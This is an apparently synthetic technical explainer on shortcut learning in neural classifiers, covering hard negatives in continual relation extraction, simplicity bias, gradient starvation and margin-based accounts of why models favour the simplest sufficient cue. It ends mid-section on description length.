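# Shortcut Learning and Hard Negatives: Why Models Trained on Easy Contrasts Fail When Similar Categories Appear Later

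## Categories, cues and hard negatives

A *cue* is any property of an input that a machine-learning model can use to predict the input's label. Shortcut learning occurs when a model classifies its training examples correctly using a cue that merely accompanies the right answer, and then fails when that cue no longer determines the label. This can happen because the cue starts to appear with different labels, or because the model has to learn a new category that shares the cue with an old one.

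*Learning Robust Representations for Continual Relation Extraction via Adversarial Class Augmentation* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a similar category appears later. A model reads a sentence and decides how two people or things named in it are related. It learns relations a few at a time and must still recognise all the earlier ones after each round, which is called *continual learning*. In the first round it learns "child", the only relation in that round that connects two people. The model can therefore recognise "child" just by checking that both entities are people, and a model that does only this passes the tests of the first two rounds. In the third round it learns "father", which also connects two people. The model then confuses the two relations, and its accuracy on "child" drops, although the "child" sentences are the same as before.

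This diagram does not show measured results. Wang and colleagues did measure a model's performance on "mother", which fell when "spouse" was added. Researchers call a sharp fall in performance on old classes *catastrophic forgetting*. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine which shortcuts their models had learned. They plausibly guess that the models relied on entity types, but the direct evidence that relation models do this comes from other experiments.

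### How a classifier works

A classifier of this kind has two parts. An encoder turns the input into a vector of numbers, h, called the *representation*. The second part computes a score for each class c, typically

s_c = w_c · h + b_c

where the weights w_c and the constant b_c belong to that class. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

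Training adjusts the encoder and the weights to reduce a *loss*, usually −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The loss approaches zero as the correct class's score rises further above the others. It depends only on the gaps between the scores of the classes in the sum, not on what those classes mean.

Suppose a model knows three relations and gives a "child" sentence a score of 6 for "child" and 0 for each of the other two, purely because both entities are people. The probability of "child" is 0.995 and the loss is 0.005, so training has almost nothing left to improve. Now add "father", and suppose its weights also come to favor pairs of people, so the same sentence scores 6 for "father" too. The probability of "child" falls to 0.499 and the loss rises to about 0.70, even though the sentence's representation and its score for "child" are unchanged.

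### Relation extraction, FewRel and TACRED

*Relation extraction* is the task of deciding which relation a sentence states between two marked entities. *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2017) gives the example "**Irene Morgan Kirkaldy**, who was born and reared in **Baltimore**", with the marked entities shown here in bold. The correct label is "city of birth". The sentence later mentions Kirkaldy's second husband, Stanley. If the two spouses were marked instead, the correct label for the same sentence would be "spouse". The first entity is called the subject, or head, and the second is the object, or tail. Each has an *entity type*, such as person, city or date. The pair of types that a relation connects is its *type signature*, which is person–city for "city of birth" and person–person for "spouse".

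Most of the experiments on this problem use two datasets. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built one of them, *FewRel*, from Wikipedia. They took sentences that name two entities and looked up each pair in Wikidata, a public database of facts. If Wikidata recorded a relation between the two, they gave the sentence that relation as a provisional label. Such labels are often wrong, since a sentence can name a woman and her son without indicating that she is his mother. At least two annotators therefore judged whether the relation followed from each sentence alone, and a third settled disagreements. Han and colleagues started with 122 relations of 1,000 sentences each. They dropped the relations with fewer than 700 correctly labeled sentences and then kept the 100 on which annotators agreed best, which left 70,000 sentences, 700 per relation.

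They also kept only one sentence for any pair of entities within each relation, because a classifier might otherwise take the shortcut of memorising pairs of names instead of reading the sentence. They describe no comparable step for entity types.

TACRED is larger and messier. The Stanford NLP Group lists 106,264 examples, drawn from the newswire and web text of a yearly contest in which systems extracted facts about given people and organisations. (The original proceedings paper has 119,474, which Zhang and colleagues corrected in a later version.) Crowd workers marked the subject, object and relation in sentences that mentioned those people and organisations. There are 41 relations, plus a "no relation" label for sentences that state none of them, which covers 79.5% of the examples. Some labels are wrong, and the Stanford group now recommends a revised version that fixes a substantial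 portion of the development and test labels, so a difference of about a point on the original deserves some caution.

FewRel and TACRED differ in ways that affect how well results carry over to ordinary text. *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification* (2021) criticises FewRel for giving every relation the same number of sentences, whatever its real frequency, and for marking mostly named entities, whereas TACRED follows the frequencies of a real corpus and includes pronouns and common nouns. Wang and colleagues use 80 of FewRel's relations. They remove part of the contrast with TACRED by deleting its "no relation" category and capping every other relation at 320 training and 40 test examples.

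### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new examples from the same source as the training data but fails under *distribution shift*, when the data differ systematically from the training data. A decision rule is any procedure that assigns an answer to every input. A rule that works only on the training data is ordinary overfitting, while the intended solution also works on new examples from the same source and under distribution shift. Standard benchmarks use new examples drawn from the same source in the same way, so both shortcuts and the intended solution pass them.

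One demonstration of shortcut learning uses small images of stars and moons. In the training images, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. A simple network learned to tell them apart and did well on new images with the same arrangement. When the experimenters broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance. At least three rules fit the training images: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the stars were larger. These rules give the same answers on all images from the same source, so testing on more of those images could not show which rule the network had learned.

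Networks trained on photographs fail in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that recognise cows on grassland but miss them on a beach, because grass had been a good predictor of "cow". They also cite a language model that appeared to have learned to reason, but performed at chance after other researchers removed superficial correlations from the dataset.

The definition leaves open who decides which solution is the intended one, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that people do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives a formal definition that requires someone to specify first which input features are relevant to the task. Any correlation between the label and another feature is then spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Sorting birds into land and water species by their background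 is a shortcut if the task is about the birds, but a good solution if the task is about habitats. Researchers also use "shortcut" for the cue itself, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the category.

### Hard negatives and near misses

In Han and colleagues' example of the FewRel task, a model must decide whether a sentence about Euler's election to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences expresses "capital of", "member of" or "birth name". The first relation connects a city and a country, the second a person and an institution, and the third a person and a name. A model can therefore choose correctly from the entity types alone, without using the word "elected". An *easy contrast* is a set of training classes that one simple cue can separate.

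A *hard negative* is an example or a class that does not belong to the target category but shares its easy cues. TACRED contains some by construction. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a person called Baldwin declines to comment and adds that JetBlue's chief executive, Dave Barger, is unavailable. The marked entities are a person and a title, just as in true examples of the relation "title", but the title is Barger's, not Baldwin's, so the correct label is "no relation". A model that relies only on entity types gets this sentence wrong during training and is penalized for it. Wang and colleagues, following earlier work, remove "no relation" from TACRED, which also removes such sentences and presumably makes the remaining contrasts easier.

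Different categories that share their easy cues, such as "mother" and "spouse", are *analogous classes*. Wang and colleagues estimate how close two relations are with BERT, a general-purpose language model that they had not yet trained on relations. They average BERT's representations of all the sentences of a relation to get its *prototype*, then compare prototypes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The nearest neighbours of "father" are "child" at 0.981, "spouse" at 0.974 and "sibling" at 0.972. The nearest neighbour of "constellation" is "occupation", at only 0.693. This is a rough proxy because it measures how similar the sentences are overall, not whether they share a particular cue. Still, the closest pairs, "follows" and "followed by" at 0.991 and "director" and "screenwriter" at 0.984, are ones a reader would expect a model to confuse.

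Hard negatives have been used to teach machines since at least Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. Winston's program learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of children's building blocks. *Vision and Description*, a 1971 MIT progress report, describes the lesson. The teacher first shows the program an arch, which the program stores as a network of relations in which two blocks stand apart and support a third. The next scene is the same except that the two supports touch, and the teacher tells the program that this is not an arch. The program compares the two descriptions, finds the contact between the supports, and adds to its concept that they must not touch. In the third scene, the blocks no longer support the top one. The teacher again rejects the scene, and the program marks support as required.

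Winston called these rejected scenes *near misses*, and in a 2010 MIT lecture he explained why they teach so much. One example of an arch gives a learner a general idea of which features might be important, but doesn't show which ones are. A near miss differs from the arch in only one respect, so that difference must be the reason it was rejected. If a scene differed in ten respects, any of them could be the reason.

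The lesson also included arches that looked different, such as one with a wedge on top instead of a brick, which taught the program to accept a broader class of tops. An example that looks different but still belongs to the category is now called a *hard positive*.

The parallel with neural networks is limited. Winston's program started with a list of relations, such as contact and support, and could mark the one responsible, whereas a neural network has no such list. A hard negative makes the shared cue insufficient for reducing the loss, which pushes training toward another cue, but that cue may not be the one that defines the category. Winston's program also had a teacher who knew which scenes were arches. *Contrastive learning*, which trains a model to place matching pairs of inputs close together and non-matching pairs far apart, does not always have such a teacher. If the procedure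 treats a matching pair as a non-match, the pair is a *false negative*, and the model learns to separate things that belong together.

### Two ways for a shortcut to break

When cows appear on beaches, the set of categories stays the same and the cue's correlation with the label shifts: a smaller share of cow pictures contain grass. When "father" joins "child", every "child" sentence still connects two people. The change is in how much the cue reveals about the label. By Bayes' rule,

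P(child | two people) = P(two people | child) · P(child) / Σ_r P(two people | r) · P(r)

where the sum runs over all the relations the model has to tell apart. While "child" is the only one that connects two people, the result is 1. With an equally common "father" it is 1/2. If "mother", "spouse" and "sibling" arrive too, each with as many sentences, as in FewRel, it is 1/5, and a model with no other cue can do no better than guess among the five. This arrival of a class that shares the cue is the subject here.

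The difference affects what a dataset's makers can do about the problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that come from careless sampling, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds, from correlations that exist in the world. Better sampling removes the photographer's signature. Even the real link between waterbirds and water has exceptions that a patient collector can photograph. But a larger collection of "child" sentences would have the same type signature throughout, because parents and children are people.

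The model should not discard the cue either. Geirhos and colleagues describe image networks that label a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Skin texture does help identify an elephant, but the networks mistakenly treat it as sufficient. Similarly, "child" requires a pair of people, but that is not its only requirement. Under this kind of training, the model has a reason to learn the other requirements only if it sees sentences that connect two people and state some other relation.

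## What a model leaves unlearned when its classes are easy to separate

A classifier learns cues that help it tell its training classes apart, so which cues are useful depends on the classes. Suppose a dataset has 100 sentences labeled "child", each connecting two people, and 100 labeled "architect", each connecting a building and a person. A rule that uses only the entity types classifies all 200 correctly. The rest of each sentence, its *context*, contains words such as "son" or "designed" that could also identify the relation, but using them cannot improve a perfect score.

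Information theory puts a number on this. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With two equally common relations, the label starts out with one bit of uncertainty. The entity types remove all of it:

H(label | types) = 0

Once the types are known, then, the context adds 0 bits about the label. Now add 100 sentences labeled "spouse", which also connect two people. The types still identify every "architect" sentence, but they cannot distinguish the other 200 from one another. Whether the rule answers "child" or "spouse" for a pair of people, it gets 100 of them wrong, so it can get at most 200 of the 300 sentences right. One bit of uncertainty remains for two thirds of the sentences:

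H(label | types) = 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 0 = 2/3 bit

The context now provides up to 2/3 of a bit of information per sentence on average. It provides the full 2/3 if the wording always shows whether the sentence is about a child or a spouse, and less if some sentences are ambiguous.

This illustration is simpler than real data. A building named after a person, for example, can leave the entity types unclear, and then the word "designed" would help even with only two relations. The calculation measures how much a model could gain from the context, which may differ from how much a particular network learns from it.

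### Correct answers produce little training signal

Training changes a network in proportion to the *gradient*, which measures how much the loss would change if a given number in the network changed slightly. For the loss −log p_y, the gradient with respect to the score of each class is

∂L/∂s_c = p_c − 1 if c is the correct class, and p_c otherwise

Everything the encoder learns from an example passes through these values, because the gradient with respect to the representation h is their weighted sum:

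∂L/∂h = Σ_c (∂L/∂s_c) · w_c

When the correct class has a probability near 1, every term in the gradient is near zero. In the earlier numerical example, the entity types alone gave "child" a probability of 0.995, so the gradient on its score is −0.005. Once "father" scores equally high, the gradient becomes −0.501, about 100 times as large. Training puts little pressure on the model to learn which words distinguish children from fathers until this happens.

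The training signal is strong at first. An untrained network gives "child" and "architect" roughly equal probabilities, so the gradients are large, and they strengthen the network's reliance on both the word "son" and the entity types, because both predict the label. Once one cue separates the classes, the gradients shrink for all of them. Networks tend to learn the simpler cue first, so the context gets a strong signal briefly and then a very weak one for a long time. As a result, the model learns a little about the context, but not much.

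Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, proved a result of this kind for a simple network. In their idealised data, an ordinary picture of a cat contains one feature common to all cats and another specific to its breed. A network trained only to tell "cat" from "dog" can reach a low loss with the common features, and Hong and colleagues showed that it learns only these well. Training on breed labels teaches it the breed features too, which makes it better even at telling cats from dogs when the common feature is faint or missing. Each breed feature appears in only one breed, so it is rarer than the common feature as well as unnecessary for telling cats from dogs. The proof doesn't separate the effect of being unnecessary from the effect of being rare.

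They also trained a network on real photographs from ImageNet21k, a large collection whose categories form a hierarchy, and varied how finely they divided the labels. Then they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the smaller ImageNet1k. The finest labels gave the best results. With only about a thousand categories, the first round of training hardly helped, although ImageNet21k has about ten times as many images as ImageNet1k. The images were the same throughout, so the difference in results came from the labels. Hong and colleagues found on another dataset that the benefit depends on a meaningful hierarchy and on labels that fit the later task, so splitting classes arbitrarily would not be enough.

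### Supervision collapse

A poorly learned cue does no harm until a new class requires it. In *CrossTransformers*, Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) coined the term *supervision collapse* for the loss of information that a network doesn't need for its training classes, including information that would help with new ones.

They demonstrated it with a Prototypical Network, which represents each class by a prototype and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. They trained the network on 712 ImageNet classes, then took 1,000 query images from 130 classes it had never seen. For each query, they found the nine images with the closest representations in a pool of 130 images from each class, old and new. If the representation captured what screws have in common, the nearest neighbors of a screw would be other screws.

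Only 34.1% of the queries had any neighbor from the correct class, while 55.3% had two or more neighbors from a single wrong training class. For one image of a screw, the network retrieved images of buckeyes, which are shiny brown seeds, both singly and in a pile. Doersch and colleagues suggest that a network learns patterns that group each training class tightly, then gives those patterns too much weight when they appear in unfamiliar objects.

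Chance explains little of this. Nine images drawn at random from the pool would include two from the same training class less than 4% of the time. But they would include one from the correct class only about 1% of the time, so the representation still held a good deal of useful information about the new classes.

A Prototypical Network learns from *episodes*, small classification problems with a few classes each. Doersch and colleagues then changed half of the episodes so that every image counted as its own class, and the network had to match randomly cropped and recolored copies of the images to their originals. Recognizing a dog was no longer enough when several of the images showed dogs. This is *self-supervised* learning, because the answers come from the images rather than from human labels. After this training, the share of queries with two or more neighbors from one wrong training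 class fell from 55.3% to 43.3%, and the share with at least one correct neighbor rose from 34.1% to 48.8%.

Classification also improved, but not consistently. In one configuration, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 68.5% on handwritten characters and from 56.5% to 58.0% on types of aircraft, which ImageNet mostly groups together. Cropping and recoloring the images without making each one its own class gave only 51.8% and 54.6%, so the gains came from the new classification problem. But with a different normalization setting, accuracy on birds fell from 71.7% to 60.9%. *Supervised Momentum Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (Majumder, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2021) repeated the nearest-neighbor test with another mixture of supervised and self-supervised training, and also found less collapse than with supervision alone.

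While preparing their test, Doersch and colleagues ran into the opposite problem: a network that sees only hard contrasts can apparently fail to learn the easy cues. The standard Prototypical Network trains only on episodes of similar classes, such as insects against other insects. Its nearest neighbors were close to random, even for images from the training classes. They say this is probably because the network never had to separate insects from cars, so a beetle and a Volkswagen Beetle could share a representation without raising the loss. A normalization step that let information leak between images in the same batch also contributed. After they fixed that step and drew each episode's classes at random from the whole training set, the neighbors improved substantially.

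### Cues that work only within one task

In continual learning, classes can be easy to separate because of how they are divided into tasks. "Child" and "spouse" may both be in the full dataset, but if they belong to different tasks, the model never has to choose between them during training. Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, calls a cue *locally spurious* if it separates the classes within one task but not the classes of all tasks combined.

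Lesort's example is a classifier for cars and bikes. If all the cars in the training data are red and all the bikes are white, but the test data has both in many colors, then color is an ordinary spurious cue. Color is locally spurious if the full training data has cars and bikes in many colors, but the first task happens to contain only red cars and white bikes. The full training data then matches the test data, and the problem arises because the model sees only part of it at a time. The entity types in "child" versus "architect" are also locally spurious if "spouse" comes in a later task.

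To show that this can lower accuracy without any forgetting, Lesort built an experiment in which forgetting was impossible. Lesort took image networks pretrained on large datasets, froze them so that their representations could not change, and trained only a linear classifier on top. The experiment used four image datasets, each split into five tasks with different classes. During each task, the classifier learned to choose only among that task's classes, and Lesort then froze the weights it had learned.

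Lesort then tested the same weights in two ways. In the first test, the classifier was given each image's task and chose among that task's classes. In the second, it chose among the classes of all five tasks, and accuracy was considerably lower.

Part of that drop is expected, since choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two. To estimate how much, Lesort ran both tests on a classifier that compares each image with the average representation of every class, and so does not select cues that distinguish one class from another. Its accuracy fell much less. A version of the linear classifier that ignores the size of the weights had a drop similar to the original linear classifier's, which suggests that the drop didn't come mainly from some tasks having larger weights and so producing higher scores. Lesort concludes that the classifiers had relied on locally spurious cues.

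This is an argument by elimination, and separately trained classifiers might produce incomparable scores for a reason the two controls miss. Still, the conclusion is consistent with training on easy contrasts, because training a "child" classifier only against "architect" does not teach it to give "spouse" a low score.

A remedy for one kind of spurious cue may not work for the other. In another experiment, Lesort added small colored squares to images as an ordinary spurious cue, and starting from a network pretrained on other images improved the results significantly. Pretraining did not solve the problem of locally spurious cues. *Replay*, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into later training, does address that problem, because the model then has to separate old classes from new ones. Methods that prevent forgetting by protecting important weights could make the problem worse.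 If the weights that detect two people were important for recognising "child", such a method would preserve those weights and the faulty rule along with them.

### Are unused cues erased or ignored?

The argument from the loss explains why training on an easy contrast puts little pressure on a network to learn the context, but a pretrained model may already represent it. BERT learned from large amounts of ordinary text before it was trained on relations, so it probably already represents the difference between a son and a wife. Training it on "child" and "architect" could erase that information or leave it in place but unused by the classifier. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly indicates that pretrained models keep such cues at first, with some damage, and that the damage grows if training continues long enough.

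Researchers usually test for this with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on a network's frozen representations. If the probe can predict a property of the input, the representations still contain information about that property. A nearest-neighbor test can't establish whether they do, because a few strong cues may dominate the distances between images even when the representations also contain weaker ones.

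Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, asked whether networks suppress irrelevant information or just ignore it. They trained networks from scratch to classify artificial images by shape, texture or color, then used probes to decode the other two properties. The probes did worse than on an untrained network but better than chance, so the networks had partly suppressed the unused cues. When two properties predicted the label equally well, one always ended up much easier to decode than the other, which was sometimes harder to decode than before training.

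Pretrained networks seem to retain more. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained image networks on data with an added shortcut, such as a background that almost always matched the type of bird, which raised the error rate on images without the shortcut. Across three datasets and four network designs, between 67% and 88% of the extra error disappeared when the final layer learned from clean images while the layers below still learned from the shortcut data. Most of the damage was thus in how the final layer used the representation, and the rest was in the representation itself.

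These experiments don't perfectly match an easy contrast. About one training image in 128 had a randomly chosen background, so the shortcut sometimes failed and the bird itself remained slightly useful. In a dataset of only "child" and "architect", the entity types always identify the correct class. *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* is a closer match in this respect.

In that 2026 paper, a network learned only the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, an image dataset that also has 100 fine categories. The experimenters compressed the network's early-layer representations, preserving only its answers about the broad categories. An existing classifier for the fine categories made errors on the compressed representations, but retraining it recovered some of the lost accuracy. A classifier's failure is therefore weak evidence that information about the fine categories is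 gone, at least from a network's early layers.

In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) make the same distinction in continual learning. They call a drop in the network's own accuracy on old classes *shallow forgetting*, and a drop in a linear probe's accuracy *deep forgetting*. Pretrained image networks showed negligible deep forgetting, even with very few stored examples to replay.

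Their mathematical analysis suggests why. Late in training, the updates affect only those directions of the representation that separate the current classes. Information in the other directions stays as it was, unless training uses *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. In that case the average signal in the unused directions after t steps is multiplied by

(1 − ηλ)^t

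where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, it would take about 693,000 steps to halve. The analysis concerns classes that are absent from the current training data, and applying it to an unused cue such as context is an extrapolation.

The most detailed evidence for language models comes from Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small models on an artificial language with known grammatical rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing constructions, but they could still interpret those constructions in a text, and their representations of them hardly changed. The ability to interpret them decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

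Luo and colleagues attribute the slow decay to random variation between training batches, which gradually moves the weights away from their pretrained values. If they are right, cutting the learning rate to a third should make the models take three times as long to stop producing the constructions, but nine times as long to lose the representations. Their measurements fitted this pattern. Weight decay could make the models lose the representations faster, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights could delay or prevent that loss.

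A similar sequence occurred in a model that learned English and French and then continued training on English alone. It stopped writing French long before 100 steps of fine-tuning, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about 100. The model recovered French immediately if French text returned before that point, but relearned it much less readily if the text returned later. The 100-step figure is specific to this small model. In larger models that write computer code, the same delay between losing an output and losing its representations appeared only in limited cases.

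However, a representation can look stable overall while many of its details change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares a language model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The raw activity vectors stayed very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.96. But when the experimenters broke them down into a large set of more specific features, the similarity fell as low as 0.557.

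*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a probe can read almost any smoothly varying property of the input from a wide enough network with random weights, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network learned that property. A probe can also miss information the network contains if the network packs many features into the same directions.

None of these experiments trained a relation extractor on an easy contrast and then checked whether it still represented the context. If the extractor does still represent the context, adding "spouse" should require less new learning, but the classifier still has to start using it. Lesort's networks could not lose any information because they were frozen, yet their classifiers still failed. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that a small store of old examples was enough to preserve the representations, but restoring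 the classifier's accuracy required a much larger store.

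## Why the simplest sufficient cue wins

When two cues each separate the training classes, as entity types and wording do for "child" and "architect", the network usually learns the simpler one. Experiments show this with artificial data, in which the experimenters control every cue.

### One easy cue and 249 harder ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined a handwritten digit and a small photograph into a single image. In one class, a zero always came with a car, and in the other, a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks learned the task perfectly. The researchers then replaced either the digit or the photograph in each test image with one from a randomly chosen image. The networks did no better than chance with random digits, but with random photographs their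 answers stayed the same and their scores barely changed. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell cars from trucks without the digits, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

This tendency is called *simplicity bias*. Shah and colleagues measured a cue's simplicity by counting the straight pieces needed in a boundary between the classes. Their simplest cue was a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates them. In a more complex cue, the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line, which takes four thresholds. They trained a network on data with one simple cue and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive. Scrambling the complex cues did not affect how well the network separated the classes, so it was using only the simple one. When they removed the simple cue, networks learned the complex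 ones from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy.

The networks could rely on the simple cue even when it was less accurate. In another experiment, it was right only 95% of the time, while each complex cue was always right. The networks still ignored the complex cues and got about 95% of new examples right, even after a search over four training settings. They got at least 98% of the training examples right, so they had apparently memorized many of the simple cue's exceptions instead of learning a complex cue, which had none. Combining several networks did not solve the problem, nor did training networks on inputs altered to fool them (adversarial training).

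These datasets are artificial, but *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found similar behavior on real images of tissue samples, textiles and terrain. The networks depended mostly on a few broad, smooth patterns, such as shading. When the researchers removed these patterns from the training and test images, accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. The networks had therefore been neglecting finer details that predicted the label better. On CIFAR-10, a standard photo dataset of everyday objects, the same change raised accuracy by only 0.6%.

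A network can learn to use the photographs in Shah and colleagues' task if training prevents it from relying on the digits. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a series of small networks on this task. After each round, Yunis used a standard decomposition to split each layer's weight matrix into directions ordered by strength, then prevented all later networks from using the three strongest input directions from each matrix. Swapping in a photograph from the other class had no effect in the early rounds but caused errors on more than 70% of the images in later rounds.

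So networks that use the photographs exist, but ordinary training doesn't find them. Even with the strongest directions blocked, the networks first used finer and finer details of the digits, and used the photographs only when little of the digit signal was left. Their accuracy on new images also fell, because the photographs are harder to classify. The method did not carry over to larger image networks. A group of networks trained this way scored 30.4% on a transfer test, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

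### Networks choose cues in a consistent order

When several cues predict the class equally well, different networks tend to prefer them in the same order. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple drawings in which each class had its own color, size, shape and orientation. They then tested the networks on drawings that mixed these properties, such as the color of one class with the shape of another. Three different kinds of network all classified the drawings mainly by color. Two ignored everything else, while the third also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers stopped color from predicting the class, the networks relied mainly on size instead.

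They then estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest network that could memorize its labels. Color took about 1,200 parameters (adjustable numbers), size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This ranking matches the networks' order of preference among the cues, although all the estimates come from one family of networks.

Their explanation is that simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights. Earlier theoretical work had found that if someone sets a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function f is at most roughly

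2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. A function with a long description is therefore exponentially less likely than one with a short description. Scimeca and colleagues checked whether training shows the same imbalance. They took networks that already classified by orientation, shifted the weights slightly at random and resumed training on the original drawings. With larger shifts, the networks increasingly ended up using color. Networks that started with color kept using it even after large shifts.

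### Gradient starvation

The abundance of simple solutions helps explain which solution training reaches, but not how learning one cue stops a network from learning another. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) traced this to gradients shrinking once the network can answer correctly using one cue.

Suppose a classifier adds up two cues, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. A positive total means the first class and a negative total means the second. Cue A is 3 for the first class and −3 for the second, while cue B is 1 or −1. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its cue, so A's weight grows three times as fast as B's. A's value is also three times as large, so A contributes nine times as much to the total. By the time the total for the first class reaches 5, the loss is about 0.007 and training has almost stopped. A contributes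 4.5 of that total and B 0.5. Without A, B would have contributed all 5. If A later points to the wrong class, the total becomes −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the classifier is confidently wrong even though B is still correct.

Pezeshki and colleagues define gradient starvation by the effect of one cue's strength on the network's final response to another. Cue 1 starves cue 2 if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

where s₁ is the strength of cue 1 and z₂* is the trained network's response to cue 2. In other words, making cue 1 stronger leaves the network less responsive to cue 2. They proved that this happens when the two cues overlap in the training examples and cue 1 is the stronger. The proof covers extremely wide networks, whose output changes almost linearly with their weights, and only two classes.

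A small change in the data can trigger the effect. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two curved groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. They then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate them, and the network used only horizontal position. Longer training, other optimizers and several common forms of regularization did not restore the curved boundary. In the original data, a few points that horizontal position could not classify were enough to make the network learn vertical position too.

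Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalizes large output scores. They tested it on handwritten digits whose color mostly matched the label in training but mostly contradicted it in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the expected accuracy from using the shapes alone was at most 75%. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, although they acknowledge tuning every method with access to the test conditions. The penalized network had still learned the color. When the shapes were erased, it was as inaccurate as the ordinary network but much less confident, so the shapes could outweigh the color when both were present.

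### The loss favors cues that need small weights

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, object that simplicity bias describes early training but doesn't explain why a network fails to learn a better cue later. They attribute this failure to the solution that the loss pushes the network toward.

The usual loss, −log p_y, never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the *margin*, which for two classes is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers. Earlier work proved that if a linear rule can separate the classes, a linear classifier trained this way gradually approaches the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This solution therefore favors any cue that achieves a large margin with a small weight.

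Puli and colleagues gave a linear classifier 300 inputs. One always matched the label. Another was a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time, but its values were ten times as large, so it needed only a tenth of the weight for the same effect. The other 298 were random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier got all of them right, but it got fewer than 40% of new examples right when the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and the noise to fit the exceptions. The result held after 50,000 passes through the data, with a training loss of about one billionth, so stopping too early doesn't explain it.

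They also proved that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue if the shortcut's values are large enough, its exceptions are rare, and there are enough noise inputs. This can hold even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) also links shortcuts to a preference for small weights, in linear models that predict a number. With enough data and no penalty on large weights, such a model hardly uses a spurious cue. A penalty makes it use the cue more, especially if the cue varies strongly in a few directions. But some penalty usually improves accuracy on new data from the same source, and the paper proves that strengthening the penalty beyond the most accurate setting would increase reliance on the cue even more. Tuning the penalty for ordinary test accuracy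 may therefore make a model rely more on a shortcut.

Puli and colleagues propose instead a loss that encourages every example to have the same margin. A perfect cue can achieve this, but a shortcut with exceptions gives large margins to the examples it fits and small ones to the rest. They tested four such losses, including spectral decoupling. On bird photographs whose background usually matches the type of bird, accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. Accuracy on the worst group also rose for celebrity photographs and online comments, though each average comes from only two runs.

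The argument for equal margins depends on the shortcut failing on some training examples. In an easy contrast, the shortcut works on every example, so a model that uses only the shortcut can also give every example the same margin. Training for equal margins then doesn't favor the better cue.

### Counting the bits

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory that predicts when a network will abandon a shortcut. The theory treats learning as compression. To send a dataset's labels to someone who already has the inputs, you could first send a rule that predicts the labels, then the information needed to correct its errors. A longer rule takes more bits to send but may need far fewer corrections. Under the *minimum description length* principle, the best rule is the one that minimizes the combined length of the rule and its corrections.

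If a rule gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send that label. This is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and almost nothing when p is near 1. Some of the cost may be unavoidable because the labels contain randomness that no rule could predict, but this part is the same for every rule and drops out of the comparison. What remains is

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × excess bits per example

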